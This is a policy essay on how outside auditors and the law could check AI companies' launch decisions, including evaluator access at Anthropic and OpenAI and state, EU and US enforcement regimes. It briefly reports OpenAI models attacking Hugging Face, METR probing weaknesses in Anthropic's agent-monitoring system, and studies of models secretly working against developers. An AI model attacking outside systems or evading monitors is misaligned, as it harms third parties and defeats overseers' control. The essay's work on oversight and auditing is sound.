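Few companies have 30 major launches to choose from. If one of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o had a missing flag, an auditor who checked three at random would have a 60% chance of picking that update, so it makes more sense to check all five. With 20 launches and one missing flag, the auditor would have to check 16 for an 80% chance of finding it.

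Sampling is more useful within a launch. Ten testers might produce several hundred conversations with a model, more than an auditor would want to read. If the model misbehaved in 5% of them, an auditor who read 59 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and could then check whether any tester had reported the behavior.

The auditor should also deliberately pick some smaller launches, such as models that were one objection short of the limit, models that the reviewer cleared within hours, and models whose launch date executives had already announced. Problems are more likely in these launches, but the auditor could not use them to estimate how often problems occur across all launches.

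### Testing a judgement without replacing it

An auditor who finds every flag still has to assess the reviewer's decision that a behaviour was harmless. The auditor may know less about chatbots than the reviewer, and would become a second reviewer if they substituted their own opinion.

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem when checking a bank's estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay. Nobody knows the right figure when the bank publishes its accounts, and managers who want to report a higher profit have a reason to guess low. Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing accounting estimates, auditors can test the figure in three ways. They can examine the managers' method, data and assumptions, work out their own figure or reasonable range, or look at what happened between the end of the financial year and the date of their report, such as whether large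 borrowers paid.

Suppose the bank expects to lose $20 million and the auditor thinks anything from $18 million to $26 million is reasonable. The auditor accepts the bank's figure, even if $22 million seems more likely. If the bank had estimated $15 million, the auditor would treat it as understated by at least $3 million, the difference from the nearest reasonable figure.

An auditor could use the same three methods to check a reviewer who cleared a flagged model. First, the auditor could check whether the reviewer read the conversations that testers attached, ran a test aimed at the testers' concern, and avoided the reasons that the promise rules out, such as users' ratings. Second, in place of a range, the auditor could give the evidence to three outside experts without telling them what happened next. If at least one of them would have cleared the model, the decision was within the range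 of reasonable opinion; otherwise, the reviewer should have to explain it. Third, the auditor could read what users reported after the launch.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey came close to this kind of outside check. METR criticised part of the evidence but accepted the conclusion, and it did not need to repeat the survey. Anthropic remained responsible for the judgement.

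ISA 540 also requires auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened, in order to detect bias. If a bank underestimated its losses five years in a row, each estimate might be defensible by itself. But if errors were equally likely in either direction, all five would be underestimates only about one time in 32. Under the standard, auditors should not fault an old estimate that was appropriate given what managers knew at the time.

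An AI company could help an outside auditor check the reviewer's judgment by having the reviewer record a probability with each decision. Suppose a reviewer clears 12 flags in two years and each time puts the chance of a real fault at 10%. One or two of those flags might well be real faults. If five were, the reviewer's estimates would be hard to defend, because that many would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the estimates were right and the cases independent. The auditor could conclude this without finding any single decision unreasonable.

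The comparison with banking fails in one respect, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers paid, while OpenAI never learns how users would have fared with a model it withheld. It is therefore much easier to tell in hindsight that a reviewer was too lenient than that one was too cautious. Leniency is the bigger worry, because the company already has plenty of reasons to notice unnecessary delays.

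### What a second panel adds

Checking the reviewer's past decisions would not reveal that the testers had been too lenient with a model from the start. A second panel might detect this, provided its members did not work for the company and had nothing to lose by objecting.

Small differences between the panels would mean little. Suppose one of the original ten testers objected to a model and three of the new ten did. If both panels had the same standards, chance alone would give the new panel at least three of the four objections about 29% of the time. If one original tester and six new ones objected, the figure would be about 3%, and the auditor should ask why the panels differed.

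If the new testers judge a model differently from the original testers, pressure on the original testers is only one possible explanation. The new testers may use chatbots for different things, or may have learned from the news what to look for. Almost anyone who tried HH today would suspect flattery. The auditor should therefore choose models whose faults never became widely known, and mix them with some that caused no trouble.

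Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An impression can never be as repeatable as a benchmark score, but repeating the assessment with a second panel shows roughly how much the impression depends on who is testing.

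### The auditor's opinion

Financial auditors choose between four kinds of opinion, and an auditor of launch criteria could adapt them.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| The company kept its promise. | The auditor saw enough evidence and found no significant breach. |
| The company kept its promise, with exceptions. | The auditor found a specific breach, or could not check one part of the process. |
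| The company did not keep its promise. | The auditor found breaches that were serious and widespread. |
| No opinion. | The company withheld so much that the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. |

The auditor's right to give no opinion is valuable because, without it, a company could hand over selected files, refuse access to everything else, and advertise that the auditor had found nothing wrong. Even a favourable opinion would only mean that a competent search had found no significant breach. Employees could probably deceive the auditor if they all agreed to keep a warning out of writing and then lied in interviews.

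### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before release, through an interface that its developer provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about the models' capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can find dangerous behaviour, but an evaluator could have tested HH for a month without learning that OpenAI's staff were uneasy about it.

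Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point more generally. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, including how a company responds to concerning behaviour, as on the model itself. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with material the public cannot see, to have the same access as employees.

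*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had attacked Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

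In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which included letting them "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That role is closer than most proposals to what an auditor of launch criteria would do.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages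 its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. A tester's complaint that a model flatters people would rarely fall into those categories.

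Gyges thinks METR is still too close to Anthropic to check it and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

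METR's published work is evidence that it does not merely approve what Anthropic does. It publicly disagreed with the company over whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove the examiners because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation.

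### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR criticized the staff survey in one of several reviews it wrote of Anthropic's Risk Reports in the year before it began working inside the company. The same method would suit auditing testers' verdicts.

Risk Reports, however, deal with catastrophes, so an outsider could review every one and never learn that testers had disliked a chatbot's manner. A review may also appear long after the launch.

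### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On 12 September Sam Altman similarly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which already test models for AI companies; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

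| Assessor | Team and time | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers |
| METR | A first phase on one training run, with a later study of monitoring planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Samples of the model at different stages of training, transcripts and monitoring records |
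| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and correct training | Access to model internals, which it studies with its own software |

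Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

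Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the unredacted report.

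Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The same restriction would be a serious obstacle to auditing launches. A model that OpenAI withholds because testers object stays internal, so an auditor could tell the committee, but not the public, what had happened.

Apollo Research's terms are somewhat different. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. According to details reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

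Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it would weaken an audit of testers' flags. A tester might say that a manager had asked in private for a change of verdict. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document supported it, the auditor could report only that a refusal had limited the findings.

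Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but delaying a report about a broken promise on a past launch would protect only the company.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise of access

Several researchers think these pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

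Von Arx also pointed out that "Nobody has access to internal Slack". So assessors with the November terms might have studied HH closely and still missed the most useful warning about it.

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but he also knows from his old job what assessors need.

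OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

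OpenAI's reply explains why a company might start cautiously, but standards were also lacking in September, when Altman made the pledge. The critics are right about the gap. Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the company is moving towards its promise or away from it.

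Charnock and colleagues recommend much stronger terms than OpenAI's. Evaluators would work continuously, with the same access as comparable employees, and would publish detailed reports at least every three months. A company could refuse a request for information only by giving the evaluator a specific reason. It would also publish its response to each report, with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted.

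### Who pays, and who is independent

Even well-informed evaluators may be less willing to criticise a company that pays them. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and a consultancy that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Transluce avoids this conflict of interest by working without payment, but unpaid work depends on donors and may be hard to sustain if every company needs an auditor all year.

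Of OpenAI's four partners, Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some lessons, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check on the company's decisions.

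### The White House accord and assurance levels

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators and have until 31 December to appoint them. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But a company can appoint an auditor by the deadline and still give that auditor a very narrow question to answer.

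*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish shallow audits from deep ones. The levels describe how much an outsider can conclude from an audit and how far the audit relies on the company's word.

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mostly of a particular system, that relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026 this was the best that existing practice offered. |
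| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. |
| AAL-3 | A further reduction in what auditors take for granted. Brundage and colleagues do not think this is feasible yet. |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either. |

Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1 and the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. The seven-step audit above would fit best at AAL-2, because the auditor would check the company's account against messages, logs and interviews but could not rule out an elaborate deception. METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than OpenAI's pilots, which provide more sensitive material than an ordinary pre-release test but each cover only a small part of the company.

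A high level would not help if the auditor examined the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check companies' claims against governance records and staff interviews, and examine how they make safety decisions. Their list of risks includes addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, which are much closer to the GPT-4o episode than are the catastrophes in most safety frameworks. Under their proposal, an auditor could reasonably ask why OpenAI had released HH.

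They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An opinion on last year's launch decisions would be a poor guide to this year's if OpenAI had since replaced its testers, reviewer or criterion. An annual audit, such as the one an Illinois law will require, could be out of date within weeks.

### Whether anyone checks the launch decision

Neither the access at Anthropic nor the pilots at OpenAI amounts to an audit of a launch decision. The table compares the published terms with what such an audit would need.

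| What the auditor needs | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion to check | METR can check Anthropic's commitments, but the company's safety policy contains no criterion based on testers' general impressions. | The promise of May 2025 exists, but no assessor's published task includes it. |
| A full list of launched and abandoned models | METR's access may be broad enough to compile one. | Assessors see selected models and training runs. |
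| Testers' notes and messages | It depends on what Anthropic's own risk teams can see. | OpenAI chooses the documents, and assessors have no access to Slack. |
| Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR. | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff who are not on the approved list. |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories. | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. |

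Anthropic gives its evaluators enough access to investigate a launch but has promised little about when testers' unease would stop one. It could adopt a soft criterion and ask METR to audit it without changing much about METR's access. OpenAI has made such a promise, but it would have to let its assessors see far more before they could check it.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover internal monitoring, security controls and model alignment first, rather than launch decisions, because internal AI use can cause severe harm before any release. That priority is reasonable after the attack on Hugging Face. But one task they describe is checking whether people properly escalate and review warnings from monitoring software. An evaluator could use almost the same method for warnings from testers.

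Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An auditor who works after the launch cannot stop it, but an evaluator who is present beforehand may become part of the decision that someone must later audit. OpenAI could avoid that conflict by having one organisation attend launch reviews and another audit them.

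The assessment that OpenAI and Transluce are planning for early 2027 would be a good place to start, because they have not settled its details. OpenAI could add the last five ChatGPT launches to the assessment's scope and give Transluce the testers' notes, the messages about each model, and permission to interview any tester alone. It would also have to let Transluce publish how many models OpenAI had abandoned and why, even if the public learned nothing else about them.

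## Making a broken promise costly

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it on launch day. When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches based on qualitative signals, it had just withdrawn a faulty model and had no particular launch at stake. By the time a tester next objects, the company may have announced a release date and told investors what to expect. Managers may override the tester without thinking they are breaking the promise, because they believe the tester is mistaken or this model is an exception.

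Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build flood defences there, but once people have moved in, it will want to protect them. People who foresee this build there anyway.

A company is more likely to keep a promise if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by launching a model now instead of in two weeks, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a breach. If it considered only money, the company would keep its promise only if discovery cost it more than $200 million. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a cost of just over $25 million would be enough. A fine of $1 million would not deter the company even if regulators caught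 every breach.

When a company breaks its promise, customers and investors can punish it to some extent by leaving. Voluntary pledges such as the White House accord, which carries no penalty, depend almost entirely on this. But users preferred HH's answers in A/B tests, so OpenAI could not count on them to object to a flattering model. Only the law could impose a larger and more reliable penalty. Broken promises would also be more likely to come to light if employees could speak safely.

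### How courts enforce a vague trigger

Courts can enforce a promise that depends on judgement. Mergers often take months to complete after the companies sign a contract, so the buyer usually bargains for the right to withdraw if the company it is buying suffers a "material adverse effect". The contract rarely specifies how large a loss counts. In Kaplow's terms, the clause is a standard, and judges have had to work out what it means.

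In January 2001 Tyson Foods, a poultry producer, agreed to buy the meat packer IBP for about $3.2 billion. After a harsh winter, IBP's first-quarter earnings were 64% lower than a year earlier, and Tyson tried to back out, partly for this reason. In *IBP v. Tyson*, the Delaware judge Leo Strine, applying New York law, held that the contract's "material adverse effect" clause protected a buyer from unknown events that "substantially threaten the overall earnings potential of the target in a durationally-significant manner". A bad quarter in a business with regular ups and downs did not meet that test. Strine admitted that the question was close but ordered Tyson to complete the purchase.

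No Delaware court let a buyer leave a merger on this ground for the next 17 years, until *Akorn v. Fresenius*. In April 2017 Fresenius Kabi, a German health care company, agreed to pay $4.3 billion for Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55% that year. Fresenius also received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn's laboratory data were unreliable. The contract gave Fresenius reasonable access to Akorn's records, and Fresenius's investigators found serious problems.

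After a five-day trial in 2018, Judge Travis Laster ruled that Fresenius could withdraw from the merger. He found that the fall in Akorn's earnings had already lasted a year, showed no sign of ending, and came mostly from Akorn's own difficulties rather than a decline across the industry. He also found that the data problems had reduced Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21%, and that this was a second material adverse effect. He warned against treating any percentage as a fixed threshold. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

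A year later, another Delaware judge heard a dispute similar to Akorn's. Boston Scientific had agreed to buy Channel Medsystems, a medical device company, but tried to back out after learning that Channel's head of quality had falsified documents. Channel had repaired the damage and the FDA had approved its device, so the judge ordered Boston Scientific to complete the deal. Both cases involved unreliable data, but by comparing them the judge could explain why they should end differently.

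Enforcing the rewritten promise would require a simpler inquiry than the one in Akorn. A judge would ask whether two testers had recorded "not ready" and whether the reviewer had given a permitted reason before the launch. The judge would not need to decide whether the model was slightly off. A tester's impression of that kind is harder to judge than a material adverse effect, for which expert witnesses can estimate a company's lost value.

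A launch promise would have to put the burden of proof on the company that wanted to launch. Otherwise, testers would have to prove that the release was unsafe, as the Challenger engineers were expected to do. Delaware courts normally make the company that invokes the clause prove the material adverse effect, which is why buyers so often lose. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), however, the court accepted that a contract could shift this burden if it did so clearly.

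### What OpenAI's promise lacks

Even if the May 2025 promise were worded precisely, it would lack most of what let Fresenius enforce its contract.

| | Akorn v. Fresenius | OpenAI's promise of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone with the right to sue** | Both companies had signed a contract, and $4.3 billion was at stake. | OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, and users gave nothing specific in return for it. |
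| **Access to documents** | Fresenius had a contractual right to see records, and the court could order more disclosure. | Outsiders see what OpenAI publishes, unless a regulator or court demands more. |
| **An independent judge** | A Delaware judge heard witnesses from both sides. | OpenAI decides whether it has kept the promise. |
| **Precedent** | Judges had been interpreting similar clauses since at least 2001. | OpenAI has explained one override in public, the launch of HH. |

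California's attorney general could try to enforce the memorandum on the Safety and Security Committee's powers, but it does not contain the May 2025 promise.

OpenAI could give large customers the right to sue by putting the rewritten promise into their contracts. A university that buys ChatGPT for its students, for example, could have the right to inspect the testers' verdicts and claim back a month's fees if OpenAI had broken the promise. The payment would have to be set carefully, because American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss, and not if it is meant purely as a punishment. A customer might also decide not to sue in order to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and would have little reason to protect people outside its own organisation.

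Courts are also slow. Strine ruled about 11 weeks after Tyson tried to leave, and Laster took more than five months. A judge could block a launch while a case continued, but only if somebody knew about the testers' objections and went to court before the launch. In most cases a court would punish a breach long after users had received the model.

### What the state laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

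SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. A chatbot that persuaded hundreds of people, in separate conversations, to stop taking their medication would not fit this definition.

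SB 53 can nevertheless make some soft criteria enforceable. Suppose a company's framework said that it would withhold a model if two of ten testers suspected it of hiding an ability to help make biological weapons. If two testers raised that suspicion and the company released the model anyway, the attorney general could sue it for breaking its framework without proving that the testers were right. A promise about flattery in the same document would be much harder to enforce, because the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

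A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could apparently relax a criterion, launch a model and explain afterwards.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

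Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

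The original act would also have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. This launch criterion was written as a standard, so a court would have decided which risks were unreasonable. Lawmakers removed the ban before it took effect.

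In New York, as in California, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the main duties. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York's Department of Financial Services can write new rules, including on what companies report and publish. The department might be able to make companies publish testers' objections about catastrophic risks without a new law.

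The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same penalties as New York's law. It also requires an independent audit every year from 2028, when its duty to comply with a framework begins. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy.

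This audit could cover launch decisions, because each framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. An auditor could therefore discover that managers had ignored a tester's warning about a biological weapon, but would have no duty to look for a warning about flattery.

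MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later date for audits leaves about a year and a half to develop the expertise they require. The penalties may be a bigger weakness, because even the smallest company covered by these duties earns $1 million in less than 18 hours.

### The European Union's AI Act

Companies have much more to lose under the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw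 or recall a model. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, but only the Commission can impose these fines.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. They commit to set criteria for how much of each systemic risk they will accept, and to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, companies must use measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. For other systemic risks, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

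That leaves some room for soft criteria. If a company thought a chatbot's influence on vulnerable users could seriously damage public health, it could include testers' verdicts among its criteria, and the Commission could ask whether it had followed them. But the company would first have to classify the problem as a systemic risk. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. HH's flattery would be hard to classify as harmful manipulation because it seems to have been an accident of training, and a tester's vague unease would be even harder to classify that way.

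### Broken promises as deception

General laws against deception have no such limit. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC, which protects American consumers, can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies, so in principle it could do the same to an AI company that broke a promise about testing.

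A first broken promise may cost a company little. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Some state laws let them sue over deceptive practices, but in California, for example, users of a free chatbot may struggle to show that a broken promise cost them money.

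Investors have a stronger claim if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money. The main federal rule against securities fraud applies to share sales by private companies as well as to trading on the stock market. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

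Courts often excuse vague statements as puffery, general boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to integrity and compliance while breaking the rules of a government insurance programme. A federal appeals court called one of the statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and dismissed the case because the statements were too general.

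OpenAI's commitment to block launches was more specific than that. But OpenAI also wrote of "weighing" different signals, so a plaintiff would have trouble proving that a particular launch broke the promise. A breach of the rewritten version would be easier to prove. If OpenAI announced that fewer than two testers had objected to a model when three had, the statement would be false, and an investor or the FTC could prove it from the testers' records.

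Regulators can also demand internal documents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the FTC is investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena is part of a cybersecurity inquiry, but a regulator investigating a launch could use the same power to obtain the testers' notes and Slack messages.

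The table shows how each law would treat a broken promise about ordinary behaviour, such as flattery.

| Law | Does it cover the promise? | Who can bring a case? | What can the company lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | No | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | No | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
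| **Illinois, SB 315** | No | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **EU AI Act** | Only if the behaviour is a systemic risk | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **FTC Act** | Yes, if the promise misled consumers | The FTC | Usually an order first, with large penalties for breaking it |
| **US securities law** | Yes, if the promise misled investors | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses and SEC penalties |

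### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

Enforcing companies' promises under deception law gives them a reason to make vague promises or none at all. A company that promises to withhold any model that draws two objections can lose in court, while one that promises to "take testers' concerns seriously" probably can't, and one that promises nothing is safer still. Anthropic loosened its policy after reporting that it had missed a deadline by three days, even though it wasn't facing a fine.

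SB 53 deals with part of this problem by making the framework compulsory, so a large developer cannot avoid the law by staying silent. The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds and decides whether to deploy a model. But the law sets no minimum for how strict those approaches must be. A company could write that its leaders will consider all relevant evidence, and it would be very hard to show that they had not.

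Lawmakers could set minimum requirements for the promise itself. The EU's Code partly does this by calling for measurable tiers and a decision not to proceed when risk is unacceptable. The law could also cover testers' judgements by prescribing the procedure and leaving the verdict to people, so lawmakers would not need to know what the next fault will look like. It could require a company to name its testers in advance, specify how many objections stop a launch, and publish every override.

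American law already requires public companies to disclose some exceptions to their own rules. Enron's board set aside the company's code of ethics so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company, and those partnerships helped hide its losses. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Public companies now have to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers, and explain why if they do not. If a company excuses a senior officer from the code, it has to tell investors within four business days. An override is a similar exception, and a company could disclose it just as quickly.

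Under the Enron rule, a board that does not want to announce an exception can decide that the code never applied to the conduct. An AI company could evade a similar law by reclassifying a tester's "not ready" as a comment on style. Requiring minimum content would help only if the law also defined an objection, for instance as any "not ready" verdict the tester had not withdrawn before seeing colleagues' answers.

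Companies would still have some freedom to choose lenient testers or a high cut-off, but those choices would be public, and customers or journalists could compare companies' cut-offs. At present, a company with a strict procedure takes a legal risk that competitors with vaguer procedures avoid.

### Protecting people who report a breach

Regulators can punish a hidden override only if someone tells them about it or they find it in the company's records. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another protected employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

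The protection is strong for those it covers. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused.

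Many testers would fall outside these rules. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover someone hired to judge a chatbot's personality. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to the California analysis, and AI companies often use outside experts as testers. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's definition. The EU's whistleblower rules do cover contractors and the self-employed.

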